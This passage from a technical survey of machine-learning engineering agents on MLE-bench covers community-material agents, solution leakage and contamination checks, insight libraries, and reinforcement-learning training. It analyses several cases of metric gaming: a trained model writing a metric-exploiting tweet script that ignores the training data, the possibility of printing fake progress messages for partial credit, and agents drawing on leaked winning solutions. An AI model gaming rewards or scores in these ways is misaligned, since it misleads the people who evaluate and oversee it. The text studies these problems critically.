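During a Kaggle competition, human contestants share ideas on a forum and publish notebooks, which combine code with results and explanations. *CoMind* introduces MLE-Live, which gives agents the same material without the solutions that winners publish afterwards. It extends MLE-bench with 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks from the benchmark's 75 competitions, all dated before the competition deadlines. Each item comes with details such as its votes and public score, which give the agent some idea of its quality.

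CoMind gives different jobs to several LLM agents. One picks out promising notebooks, and another rates them for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency. A third proposes new ideas based on these ratings and on its record of earlier ideas. Four coding agents then work on separate solutions in parallel. Another agent scores their predictions on validation data whose labels are hidden from them. Successful solutions join the pool of notebooks, so the next round can build on them as well as on human work.

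With OpenAI's o4-mini as its backbone, CoMind earned medals in 36.0% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. It could read other people's code, but its access to their shared datasets and trained models was restricted because some of those models may have been trained on rows that MLE-bench uses as test data.

The developers also tried simpler ways of using the community's material, giving AIDE either the most popular notebook or a search tool for the ten most popular discussions and notebooks. They ran every agent on 20 Lite competitions with the same backbone and a five-hour limit. The table shows average win rates. Sequence-to-sequence tasks turn one text into another, such as by writing out numbers as words.

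| Kind of task (number of competitions) | AIDE | AIDE with a popular notebook | AIDE with a search tool | CoMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (8) | 52.5% | 45.9% | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Tables (4) | 48.3% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 66.4% |
| Text classification (3) | 61.0% | 15.7% | 33.8% | 74.0% |
| Sequence-to-sequence (2) | 22.8% | 50.3% | 55.0% | 40.8% |
| All 20, including three not shown | 51.2% | 46.9% | 51.0% | 66.8% |

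On average, access to other people's work did not improve AIDE's win rate. It raised the rate a lot on tabular and sequence-to-sequence tasks but lowered it a lot on text classification. The developers say that both versions with community material beat plain AIDE on most of their measures, but win rate is an exception. The drop on text classification may be due to the one-hour limit on each script's running time. The developers blame this limit for CoMind's weak sequence-to-sequence results, because CoMind tried to retrain large language models and often failed to finish. A script based on a popular notebook written for a longer session could also run out of time.

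CoMind did much better than either version of AIDE that had similar material, and its results dropped when the developers removed that material. So an agent can benefit from other people's notebooks, but it may need to compare several and test what it borrows. DS-Agent's trouble with more than one example also suggests this. Part of CoMind's lead probably comes from its parallel coding agents, which would be useful even without public material.

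### Live search or a prepared library

Du and colleagues gave MLEvolve, an agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a much smaller library than AutoMind's. It lists suitable models for each type of task, with brief notes on how to use them. The agent can consult the list when it writes its first draft, and after that it relies on a memory of its own run. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it earned medals in 65.3% of runs on the full benchmark in 12 hours per task. When Du and colleagues removed the list and the memory together, the medal rate on Lite fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, or from 18 competitions to 15, but this test doesn't separate the list's effect from the memory's.

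The tests of DS-Agent, AutoMind and CoMind that removed or added outside material all used backbones from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have been trained on more recent text, so they may need less help to avoid an older method like ResNet, and a short list may be enough. They will still have little information about work published after their training.

Live search works for any kind of task that people have written about, whereas a library helps only with tasks for which its builders have collected material. The 455 competitions in AutoMind's library narrow this gap considerably, and its papers help with subjects that Kaggle rarely covers.

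Live search can also find work published after a library was last updated, but it may not return the newest work. The image models that MLE-STAR favoured in 2025 dated from 2019 and 2021, so they were newer than ResNet but already four to six years old. MLE-STAR also failed to find RealMLP, a 2024 neural network for tabular data, and used it only after a person added a description by hand.

A library takes work to collect and label, but every later task can use it with little extra work. An agent with live search has to find and test its candidates again for each task, though this did not make MLE-STAR slower than AIDE overall. Libraries also need upkeep. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, discusses the "swamping problem", in which the effort of searching a growing collection of cases eventually outweighs the benefit. He built a case bank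 that admits a solution only after five quality checks and stores its code alongside its scores. In his small test on two competitions, accuracy on Spaceship Titanic was slightly higher with the bank (81.5% against 81.0%), but on the other competition the agent improved more without it. The cases came from the agent's work on the same competition, so the test does not show whether they would help with a new one.

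A prepared library gives researchers far more control over what the agent reads than a live web search does. They can inspect the library, remove everything about the target competition, as Luo and colleagues did, or exclude material published after a deadline, as in MLE-Live. They can also rerun the experiment later with the same material. Live searches are harder to repeat because web pages and search rankings change, and a search about a finished competition can turn up the winner's own account of how they won. To get comparable control over a live search, researchers would have to block such pages in advance, or record every page the agent opened and check them afterwards.

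## Telling transferable knowledge from a leaked answer

An agent with web access might start the taxi-fare task by finding a post about how bicycle-hire companies predict demand. An engineer with a new taxi dataset could read the same post, so a good score would still be evidence of how well the agent would do on new tasks. The agent might instead find the winning team's write-up from the taxi-fare competition. No such write-up would exist for a new dataset, so a medal that depends on it is much weaker evidence.

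Solution leakage is access to information about the target task that would not be available for a new task, such as the winning solution. Jin and colleagues distinguish it from the more familiar train-test leakage, in which a script lets information from the test data into its training. MLE-STAR checks its scripts for train-test leakage, such as filling in missing values with averages from the test rows. A script can pass this check even if its main idea came from the winning team.

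### Three ways a solution can reach the agent

A leaked solution can reach the agent through the backbone's weights $\theta$, a web search that adds to its outside knowledge $k$, or stored insights from related tasks. These insights are part of $k$ if they come from a prepared library, or part of $m$ if they come from the agent's own notes.

The first channel, pretraining, is the hardest to close, because a backbone may have learned from public Kaggle material long before the test. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the base model of GPT-4 the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic practice dataset, and it reproduced several more. One famous dataset is weak evidence of how much of MLE-bench a model could recite, but the result shows that models can memorise rows of data as well as methods. MLE-bench therefore forbids agents from writing predictions into the submission file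 themselves and requires the predictions to come from a separate model, such as one the agent has trained. This rule stops agents from submitting remembered labels but not from using remembered methods.

Web search during the run is easier to control because researchers can switch it off, but restricting it is harder. Jin and colleagues let one of their agents follow links from the write-ups of other competitions, and they blocked 1,985 URL patterns to keep it away from just 12 target tasks. They took these patterns from the targets' descriptions, write-ups and notebooks, so a blog post that none of those mentioned could still get through. They also note that the MLE-STAR and MARS papers do not report limiting searches to material about other tasks.

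Jin and colleagues found that developers of prepared insight libraries often do not report whether they removed the target tasks. Their paper uses "data leakage" only for what an agent reads while solving a task, and treats exposure during pretraining as a separate problem, contamination.

### Related competitions and the order of tasks

To prevent leaks, R&D-Agent and ML-Master 2.0 removed everything filed under the target competition's name, but the solution can remain under another name. For example, Kaggle has hosted two AI Mathematical Olympiad competitions, Progress Prize 1 and Progress Prize 2, in which contestants build programs that solve mathematics problems. If the first is the target, a filter on its name leaves the second in the library. According to Jin and colleagues, the second competition's description states that it builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks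 reuses code from the first competition's winner. An agent could therefore copy part of the winning solution without opening a page about its target.

An agent that takes on the second prize, however, can fairly read everything about the first, because contestants for the second prize could do the same.

The order of tasks raises a similar issue for agents that keep notes between tasks. MLE-bench includes both the 2020 and 2021 editions of Plant Pathology, a competition on leaf diseases. Lessons from 2020 are fair preparation for 2021. But an agent that works on the 2021 edition first can apply ideas to the 2020 edition that nobody had at the time, including ideas that grew out of the 2020 results. Jin and colleagues accept that an agent may gain experience as it goes, since people do too, but they ask that the tasks follow a chronological or causal order, so that each task comes before any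 task it influenced.

### What the contamination checks can detect

Chan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of pretraining directly. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so the team measured a model's familiarity with a document as

$$F(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the document's tokens (words or pieces of words) and $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. For each competition, they averaged the familiarity of GPT-4o's base model with the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which winners typically wrote. It did not correlate with how well GPT-4o performed on the competition.

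This would detect a strong, general advantage on familiar competitions but could miss a smaller one. A plainly written post is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Famous competitions may also be harder, which could cancel the benefit of having read about them.

In a second experiment, the team rewrote all 75 task descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent did not strictly need. GPT-4o with AIDE earned medals in 8.4% of runs with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals, so it did not seem to depend on recognising the original wording. Given the standard errors (1.0 and 0.6 percentage points), the experiment cannot rule out an effect of about two points, a quarter of the medal rate. It also changed only the descriptions, so a model could perhaps still recognise a dataset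 from its column names. Chan and colleagues found no systematic inflation of GPT-4o's scores but do not guarantee the same for later models.

A program called Dolos checked for copied code by comparing each submission with the 50 top notebooks from the same competition. The rules disqualify any attempt with a similarity above 60%. Dolos found no plagiarism among the medal winners.

Brilliantov and colleagues argue that Dolos's default score can miss partial copying because it divides the code that two files share by all the code in both. If an agent copies a 100-line script from a 1,000-line notebook, the shared code is only about a tenth of the total, far below the 60% limit. They instead used containment, which divides the shared code by the length of the shorter file and gives 100% in this example.

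The researchers compared code from Malena, their plain coding agent, with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench tasks. As a baseline, they compared the human solutions with each other. They also compared embeddings of the code, which can be similar even when the exact wording differs. The table shows both measures, where 1 is the highest possible similarity.

| Measure | Files compared | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
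|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Two human solutions | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Containment | Malena and a human | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Embedding similarity | Two human solutions | 0.735 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Embedding similarity | Malena and a human | 0.773 | 0.896 | 0.919 |

A pair counted as suspicious if both its containment and its longest run of matching code were above the 95th percentile for human pairs. None of the 924,750 pairs involving Malena met both conditions, which is good evidence against copied code. Kagglers evidently share far more code with each other than Malena shares with them. The embedding results are less clear. The typical similarity between Malena and a human was slightly higher than between two humans, but Malena's closest matches with humans were less similar than the closest matches between humans.

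An agent can copy an idea without producing similar code, and none of these measures can identify where an idea came from. In one of Brilliantov and colleagues' examples, from a 2019 competition on detecting eye disease, Malena used pseudo-labelling with both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 as its backbone. In this technique, a trained model's predictions for unlabelled images become extra training data. With GLM 5.2, Malena repeated the process over several rounds and gave the pseudo-labelled images a fifth of the normal weight, while with Kimi K3 it wrote a simpler version. No run by the other agents in that comparison used this form of the technique.

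Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as independent rediscovery, but they also call pseudo-labelling a technique from the Kaggle community, and both backbones could have learned it from Kaggle posts. A backbone could produce the same code whether it had learned that the method often helps when labelled images are scarce, which would transfer to new tasks, or remembered that the method did well in this particular competition, which would be a leaked answer.

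An LLM can compare ideas more directly than a program that matches code. Nam and colleagues had one compare MLE-STAR's solutions with Kaggle discussions of the same competitions, and it judged the solutions sufficiently novel. That verdict depends on which discussions the LLM sees and how much difference counts as novel. A script could combine a winner's most important trick with many ordinary steps and still be judged novel overall.

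Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a model that had memorised solutions should be able to write a good one in a single response, but the model did much better when it could run code and respond to the results. This is evidence against word-for-word recall of a complete solution. It is weaker evidence against remembered strategies, because an agent that knows the winning method may still need hours of debugging and training to make it work.

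### A benchmark that controls the sources

Jin and colleagues built a benchmark that limits leakage from the start. MLE-InsightBench (October 2026) consists of 160 Kaggle competitions that began in 2020 or later. For each one, they collected the write-ups of teams in the gold-medal zone and any gold-medal notebooks that needed no outside data. They grouped the competitions into 12 domains, such as medical images, finance and sports tournaments, by comparing embeddings of their descriptions.

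They then held out one competition per domain as a target and used the other 148 as sources, excluding any that the target could have influenced, such as a later edition or a contest whose entrants reused the target's solutions. Earlier editions remained available, as they would be to a person. This rule keeps more competitions than a strict date cut-off would, but it relies on the researchers' ability to trace influence. They could miss a trick that spread informally from a target to a later contest.

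An LLM agent reads the sources and condenses them into three kinds of insight. There are 148 competition insights, each about how the winners of one contest succeeded, and 12 domain insights with advice that several contests support. Another 16 insights cover common problems and their fixes. Most pair a condition with an action, so the solving agent can skip advice that does not apply. Producing them cost $903.

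The solving agent has no access to the web or the hidden labels. It receives the insights for its target's domain and all 16 on common problems. Jin and colleagues ran it six times on each target with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the backbone, one GPU and a limit of 12 hours. In one version, the opening context contained the full text of every insight. In another, it contained the full domain insight but only short descriptions of the others, which the agent could open as needed. They also tested each kind of insight separately.

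| Insights available | Average normalised score | Targets with a significant gain, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – |
| All three kinds, most opened on demand | 0.676 | 11 of 12 |
| All three kinds, in the opening context | 0.673 | 10 of 12 |
| Domain insight only | 0.595 | 2 of 12 |
| Competition insights only | 0.608 | 4 of 12 |
| Common problems only | 0.611 | 0 of 12 |

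The rise from 0.302 to 0.676 is the basis for the headline gain of 123.9%. That percentage depends heavily on the normalisation. Each competition has its own metric, so Jin and colleagues convert a raw score $x$ on target $t$ into

$$N = \frac{x - L_t}{U_t - L_t}$$

where $L_t$ and $U_t$ are the worst and best scores on that target among the runs in the first three rows of the table. The average run therefore moved from 30% to 68% of the way between the worst and best runs. This is a large improvement, but it does not mean that the models' predictions became more than twice as accurate.

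On one target, which involves matching photographs of the same scene, the accuracy measure rose by two-thirds, from 21.1 to 35.2, while the normalised score rose by 680.8%. The normalised gain is so large because the average run without insights scored only about two points above the worst run. A single much worse run would have lowered $L_t$ and made the percentage far smaller without changing the agent's typical performance.

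The sources for that target also included an unusually similar competition, the previous year's edition of the same one, and agents that opened a competition insight typically chose the most similar one. With a stronger backbone, GPT-6.1-Sol, the insights raised accuracy from 42.8 to 52.0, past the gold-medal threshold of 43.34. On a different target, predicting how many likes YouTube videos receive, the insights did not significantly help either backbone, and neither reached the human median.

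With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent opened the longer texts in only 19 of its 72 runs in the on-demand version, and the domain insight alone produced almost four-fifths of the full gain. A page or so of general advice may therefore provide much of the benefit. Part of the gain could also come from extra effort, since the agent worked 28% longer with insights and generated more than three times as much reasoning text. Jin and colleagues did not test irrelevant advice of the same length, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. But extra time cannot explain the whole gain, because the agent in the on-demand version matched the baseline's final validation score after only 80 minutes.

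The benchmark cannot control what is in the backbones' pretraining data. Its targets date from 2022 to 2025, so that data may describe the winning solutions. Jin and colleagues argue that this affects every version equally, including the one without insights, and so mainly inflates the absolute scores. The argument is mostly convincing, although good advice could also help a model recall a solution from its pretraining data.

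### How advice about other forecasts helped with energy

In the clearest example of transfer, the target task is to predict how much electricity customers with solar panels in Estonia will produce and consume each hour. The metric is mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and actual values. The agent's script receives the hidden test one day at a time, and the latest electricity readings and customer records are always two days old.

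In one run without insights, the agent based its predictions on customer records from the same day and on averages of recent readings, up to two hours before the hour being predicted. The historical data contained both, so the validation error was a respectable 29.24. Both were missing from the hidden test data, so the script replaced them with zeros, and the error rose to 234.15.

In a run with insights, the agent made three changes. It used only readings at least 48 hours old, and it matched each prediction with customer records from two days earlier. It also predicted solar production per unit of installed capacity and multiplied by the current capacity, to account for customers who had added panels. The validation error rose slightly to 31.91, but the hidden-test error fell to 57.12.

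| Example run | Validation error | Hidden-test error |
|---|---|---|
| Without insights | 29.24 | 234.15 |
| With insights | 31.91 | 57.12 |

The four source competitions in this domain covered COVID-19 cases, retail sales and the number of very small businesses in each US county, and none involved energy. In the county competition, some entrants tested their forecasts with census figures that came out after the dates they were forecasting, so their models looked better than they were. The domain insight includes a general rule drawn from this mistake, which is to match each value to the date it became available. The advice about capacity came from the same competition, where the target was a rate and the population used to calculate it changed from year to year.

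The main lesson is that a validation test should use only information that will be available when the model makes real predictions, and this would apply equally to a new taxi dataset. A column with the average fare for each hour might look useful in historical data, but when a model predicts a fare at 9:10, the fares of rides that start at 9:30 do not exist yet.

The two runs were typical. Over six runs each, the average hidden-test error was 228 without insights and 64.8 with them, and every run with insights beat the best run without them. The agent used the same backbone in both cases, so any memory of the winning solutions was not enough by itself. But the mistake was basic, and a stronger backbone might have avoided it without insights. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol only on two other targets.

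### Why old solutions change the meaning of a score

There is no reason to forbid agents from reading old solutions when they work on a new task, since human engineers read them too. A company that wants to predict taxi fares should want its agent to read every relevant write-up, including the one by the winners of the Kaggle taxi-fare competition, because their solution may also work on the company's data.

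The problem arises when researchers use the old competition as a test. The original contestants could read about earlier contests, but not about the solution that would win theirs. An agent that reads the winning solution shows that it can find a good solution and make it run, which is useful. But its medal doesn't show that it would have done well against those contestants, or that it could handle a task no one has solved yet. CoMind uses material from before the deadline, which makes the comparison fairer because the original contestants could read the same notebooks.

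Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Chan and colleagues asked developers to report whether their agents had internet access and whether the prompts contained partial or complete solutions to Kaggle competitions, but the group's public leaderboard had no column for either in early 2026. Its "known leakage" column covered only test labels that some task files expose, and it relied on developers to disclose the problem. Two of the 26 entries had a mark in that column.

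Jin and colleagues report that users' concerns about leakage through web searches, prepared libraries and memories were among the reasons for the pause in new submissions. In March 2026, someone complained on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had been inconsistent about which entries they separated from the main ranking. Some of the criticism also concerned agents that received hidden-test results during their runs.

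Outsiders also could do little to check whether an agent had followed MLE-bench's rule against viewing solutions online, since 12 of the 26 entries had no public source code.

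## Reinforcement learning on one competition at a time

An agent can improve without looking anything up, by training on the scores of its own programs. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tested how much this could improve a small language model. They trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions.

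The model reads a short task description with a few rows of data, then writes a plan of three to five sentences and a script. Half of the prompts ask for a new solution and half ask for an improvement to an earlier one. The harness runs the script, and MLE-bench's grader scores the predictions to give the reward. After every 128 programs, an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights. PPO works much like the simple rule given earlier but limits how far one update can change the policy. The team trained until the reward stopped improving, which took one to three days per task on eight A100 GPUs.

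### Why ordinary training favours fast programs

A machine-learning script can run for a second or for days. If the trainer waited for the slowest script in every batch, most machines would sit idle. Large training systems therefore often run scripts on many machines at once and update the model asynchronously, as soon as enough results arrive. Fast scripts are then overrepresented in the results, and the slowest may hit the time limit and return none.

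Random Acts of Pizza is a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ordinary asynchronous training led the model to use logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, took longer but scored 0.65.

To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues consider an action $a$ that takes $\Delta t_a$ seconds. They estimate that a training period of length $T$ yields

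$$n_a \approx \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_a}$$

results from that action. Each result adds its reward above average, $R_a - b$, times the gradient, so the action's total contribution to the update is

$$G_a = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,T}{\Delta t_a}\,(R_a - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The duration in the denominator is the source of the bias. The duration-aware gradient multiplies each result by $\Delta t_a$, which cancels it:

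$$G'_a = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,T\,(R_a - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the model is equally likely to write a script that takes 1 second and one that takes 100. In 10,000 seconds, the formula gives 5,000 results from the fast script and 50 from the slow one. With duration weighting, each slow result counts 100 times as much as a fast one, so the two scripts have equal weight in the update. In practice, the trainer divides each duration by the batch average, about 2 seconds here, to avoid very large updates. The slow script's half of the update is still noisier because it is based on only 50 results.

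The 100-to-1 ratio assumes that each script gets half of the machine time. If each machine instead finished one script before drawing the next at random, it would complete about as many slow scripts as fast ones in the long run. The bias comes from updating the model before the slow scripts have finished. In the team's algorithm, the harness starts more scripts than it needs and updates the model once the first 128 finish. If it started 256, half of them fast, nearly all of the first 128 results would come from the fast script. Extra weight helps a slow script only if it finishes in time. In the paper's final version, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) prove that the weighted update points in the right direction on average, but the proof also assumes that a result's frequency is inversely proportional to its script's running time.

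Duration weighting improved the best scores by an average of 3.85% over ordinary PPO. The model found slower but better methods, including a script for the pizza competition that ran for 115 seconds and scored 0.66. Average running time still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues explain by saying that good programs are generally fast.

Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead subtract a time penalty from the reward $R$. The new reward is $R - \rho\,\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the running time and $\rho$ estimates how much reward a good policy earns per second. With a hypothetical $\rho$ of 0.001, a script that scores 0.65 in 30 seconds receives a reward of 0.62, less than one that scores 0.64 in one second. Because a script that crashed immediately would otherwise receive almost no time penalty, every failure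 loses ten points and receives the penalty for the full time limit, usually ten minutes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite. Within a fixed time budget, it scored 19.2% better than a model trained on the score alone, on an average that excludes the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. A time penalty makes sense for a developer with a tight computing budget, while duration weighting suits one who wants the best score regardless of running time.

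### Partial credit for programs that fail

A weak model has little to learn from test scores alone. A script that crashes on its first line and one that saves good predictions in the wrong folder both fail to produce a submission. Yang and colleagues therefore give partial credit for completed steps. Before a script runs, a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B, whose weights never change, inserts print statements after steps such as loading the data and training the model. A text search then checks the output for seven possible messages.

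A failed script gets −10 points plus 0.1 for each message, so one that imports its packages, loads the data and then crashes gets −9.8. A valid submission gets its score, usually between −1 and 1, with the sign reversed if a lower score is better.

The model in training must not insert these messages, because it could print "loaded data" without loading anything, and the reward would reinforce that behavior. Freezing the second model largely prevents this, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that cheating is still possible. The text search presumably counts a message regardless of which model wrote it. The reward scale limits the incentive to cheat, since a failed script with all seven messages gets only −9.3, far below a typical valid submission.

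Partial credit improved the best scores by 22.06% on average, much more than duration weighting did. Much of this gain probably came from getting scripts to work at all. Without partial credit, one training run on the 2020 Plant Pathology competition never produced a valid submission.

However, a valid submission need not involve machine learning. In one competition, the task is to pick out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. The metric is the Jaccard score, which divides the number of words two phrases share by the number of distinct words across both. In one experiment, the model ended up writing a script that never opened the training data. The script computed the Jaccard score between each word of a tweet and the whole tweet, then chose the word with the highest score.

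Yang and colleagues describe this as exploiting the metric, but it was a poor exploit. In a tweet of ten distinct words, every word scores one tenth, so the script picks the first. The script still received a much higher reward than one that crashes. Partial credit makes it easier for the model to reach working machine-learning scripts. But a working script gets no extra reward for using machine learning, so such shortcuts remain possible.

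### Results on the 12 tasks

Yang and colleagues took their baselines from the original MLE-bench experiments, in which AIDE ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, three frontier models of 2024. The GPT-4o runs lasted 100 hours and the others 24. The table shows averages over three runs. For the trained model, each run's result is the best of 128 final scripts.

| Task | Better score | Untrained Qwen with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | Best of the three frontier models | Qwen after training |
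|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in comments | Higher | 0.870 | None valid | None valid | 0.895 |
| Essay grading | Higher | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.794 (Claude) | 0.746 |
| Pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.638 (GPT-4o) | 0.663 |
| Phrases in tweets | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.448 (Claude) | 0.596 |
| Tabular data, May 2022 | Higher | 0.787 | 0.743 | 0.939 (Llama) | 0.913 |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.957 (GPT-4o) | 0.951 |
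| Patent phrases | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.805 (Claude) | 0.527 |
| Plant Pathology 2020 | Higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.990 (Claude) | 0.970 |
| Leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.436 (Claude) | 0.124 |
| Transparent conductors | Lower | 0.178 | 0.083 | 0.072 (GPT-4o) | 0.059 |
| Authors of horror stories | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.487 (Llama) | 0.404 |
| Chatbot preferences | Lower | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.269 (Llama) | 1.081 |

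The trained model beat the untrained one on all 12 tasks, often by a wide margin. Simpler training did not work as well. On the pizza task, fine-tuning the model on its own higher-scoring attempts gave scores of 0.59 and 0.62, while the original model scored 0.60 in the same test.

Yang and colleagues report that the trained model beat the frontier baselines on 8 of the 12 tasks and scored 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE. The averages in the table show only seven wins; on each of the other five tasks, at least one frontier model did better.

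Weak runs by Claude account for a good part of the 22%. Even the untrained Qwen model outscored Claude on both tabular tasks and the horror stories, and these three tasks contribute about 9 of the 22 percentage points. Claude's average of 0.645 on the December 2021 data has a standard error of 0.315, so at least one run must have gone very badly. Claude had no valid submission on the insults task, and the average comes to 22% if that task counts as a tie.

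The baselines also leave out the strongest agent in the original experiments, AIDE with o1-preview, which won medals about twice as often as AIDE with GPT-4o. Frontier models have improved greatly since 2024, so these results are no evidence that a trained 3-billion-parameter model would beat a current frontier model.

The two sides also used different hardware. Training took between 192 and 576 GPU-hours per task, while a standard AIDE run had 24 hours on one slower A10. But Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, so the total computing used is hard to compare. Yang and colleagues point out that extra time helped AIDE little. On the leaf-species task, GPT-4o's average error was higher after 100 hours (0.846) than after 24 (0.656).

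### Training and testing with the same grader

Unlike an agent in the standard MLE-bench setup, the model received the grader's score for every valid script it wrote during training. The 2025 version of the paper describes this reward as performance on the test split, and the same grader also produced the final results. Neither version describes separate test data held out from training.

The training settings list 100 epochs and a batch size of 128. If each epoch was one batch, the grader scored up to 12,800 scripts per run. A Kaggle contestant with five submissions a day would need about seven years to get that many scores, and Kaggle would still compute the final ranking on different data.

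The model has no access to the hidden labels, but the scores carry information about them. A script that happens to suit these test rows gets a higher reward, so training favours it even if it would do no better on new rows. The small differences between repeated runs do not rule this out, because every run used the same test rows. The effect is unlikely to explain the result on leaf species, where the trained model's error was less than a third of Claude's. It could explain much of a narrow lead, such as 0.663 against 0.638 on the pizza task.

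Reporting the best of 128 final scripts adds to the problem. Yang and colleagues defend the number by noting that AIDE also keeps the best of many scripts, on average between 277 and 681 in the four tasks they checked. But AIDE chooses by validation score and is therefore subject to the selection gap, while the trained model's best script was the one with the highest hidden-test score. The result also depends heavily on the number of scripts. On the pizza task, the best of 8 scored 0.621, slightly below Claude, while the best of 64 scored 0.663. Similar selection would also help the baselines. It roughly doubled AIDE's medal rates in the tests by Chan and colleagues.

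A cleaner experiment would set aside part of the training data, use it both to compute the reward and to choose the final script, and run the grader only once, at the end. Tian and Yang did not do this in their follow-up either. Their reward again comes from the MLE-bench grader, and the prompt includes the score the model has to beat.

Yang and colleagues ask how best to spend computing power on a task that comes with a reliable way to score solutions, and using the grader is less of a problem for that question. An engineer who wants to make a program run faster has such a task, because she can time every version on the real machine. But a company that wants to predict next month's taxi fares can score its models only on past rides, and the script that does best on those rides may not be the best one next month.

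### What the trained model knows about other tasks

Yang and colleagues included a competition only if the untrained model could produce a valid submission within 128 attempts, since otherwise training would have had no successful attempts to learn from. The results therefore cover a small and relatively easy part of MLE-bench, and some of its competitions have known flaws.

Each trained model was also tested only on the task it had trained on. The pizza model may have learned practices that would help with taxi fares, such as combining several kinds of features or saving predictions in the right format, or it may equally have learned to reproduce one good script for the pizza data. Either would lead to the same score. Until someone tries the model on another task, this kind of training is best seen as a long solution search that stores its progress in the model's weights instead of a tree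 of scripts.

Yang and colleagues leave multi-task training and generalisation to new tasks for future work. Testing for transfer requires a different set-up, such as that of *AceGRPO* (2026), which trains on 134 competitions and excludes 68 that overlap with MLE-bench.

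## Reinforcement learning across many tasks

A company with a new taxi dataset would rather use a model that already works well on such data than train one for days on that dataset alone. Some developers therefore train a model on many competitions, fix its weights and test it on other competitions. They can use hidden-test scores from the training competitions as rewards without biasing the evaluation, because the test competitions have separate labels.

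The main obstacle is again running time, since a single script can take hours. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, timed scripts by Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 MLE-bench tasks and found an average of 196 seconds. Reinforcement learning needs several attempts at each task to tell good actions from bad ones. At that rate, four attempts of 20 scripts each would take about 4.4 hours of machine time. If the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, those hours yield only four rewards, and none of them can be traced to particular steps among the 20.

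### ML-Agent and single-step training

Liu and colleagues avoided long attempts by training ML-Agent on one step at a time. They first ran a GPT-4o-mini agent on nine tasks, four from the earlier benchmark MLAgentBench and five from MLE-bench. This gave them 10,000 recorded runs, which they call expert trajectories, each with at most 15 steps and 30 minutes of running time.

Agents tend to propose the same few edits in every run. To get more variety, ML-Agent used an LLM to write many ideas about the data, the model and the training procedure, then kept a set of dissimilar ones. Each run began with one to three of these ideas in random order. In the taxi task, one run might start with a distance column and a lower learning rate, and another with a neural network. ML-Agent's backbone then learned to reproduce the actions recorded in these runs, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

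Reinforcement learning came next. From the recorded runs, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 states, each containing the task description and everything that had happened up to some step. The model reads a state and writes the next action, the harness carries it out, and the reward follows immediately. Nobody has to run the earlier steps again. Training maximises

$$J_{\text{step}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\big]$$

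where $d_E$ is the distribution of states in the expert's runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning would draw $s$ from the states that the model itself reaches.

The reward has three cases:

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{invalid action or failed script} \\ 0 & \text{valid action without an edit, or a limit such as memory} \\ \dfrac{m' - m}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}} & \text{edit that runs} \end{cases}$$

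Here $m$ and $m'$ are the scores before and after the edit, $m_{\text{init}}$ is the score of the script the agent starts with, and $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best human score. If the starting taxi script has an error of nine dollars and the best human has an error of three, an edit that lowers the error from five dollars to four receives a reward of $(4-5)/(3-9)$, or one sixth. Dividing by $m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}$ puts dollars and percentages on a common scale, and the zero case lets the agent inspect files without a penalty.

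Because it trains on stored states, ML-Agent practises only on situations that GPT-4o-mini got into, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024. ML-Agent gets no practice at repairing mistakes that never occur in the recorded runs, or at improving scripts better than any in those runs. The immediate reward is also zero for an edit that leaves the score unchanged but makes a large improvement possible two steps later.

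Liu and colleagues argue that the model's own states would be of little use early in training, when it often gets the action format wrong, and change only slightly later as the weights change. The second point doesn't answer the objection, because the model's states could be stable and still differ from the expert's.

### What ML-Agent learned from nine tasks

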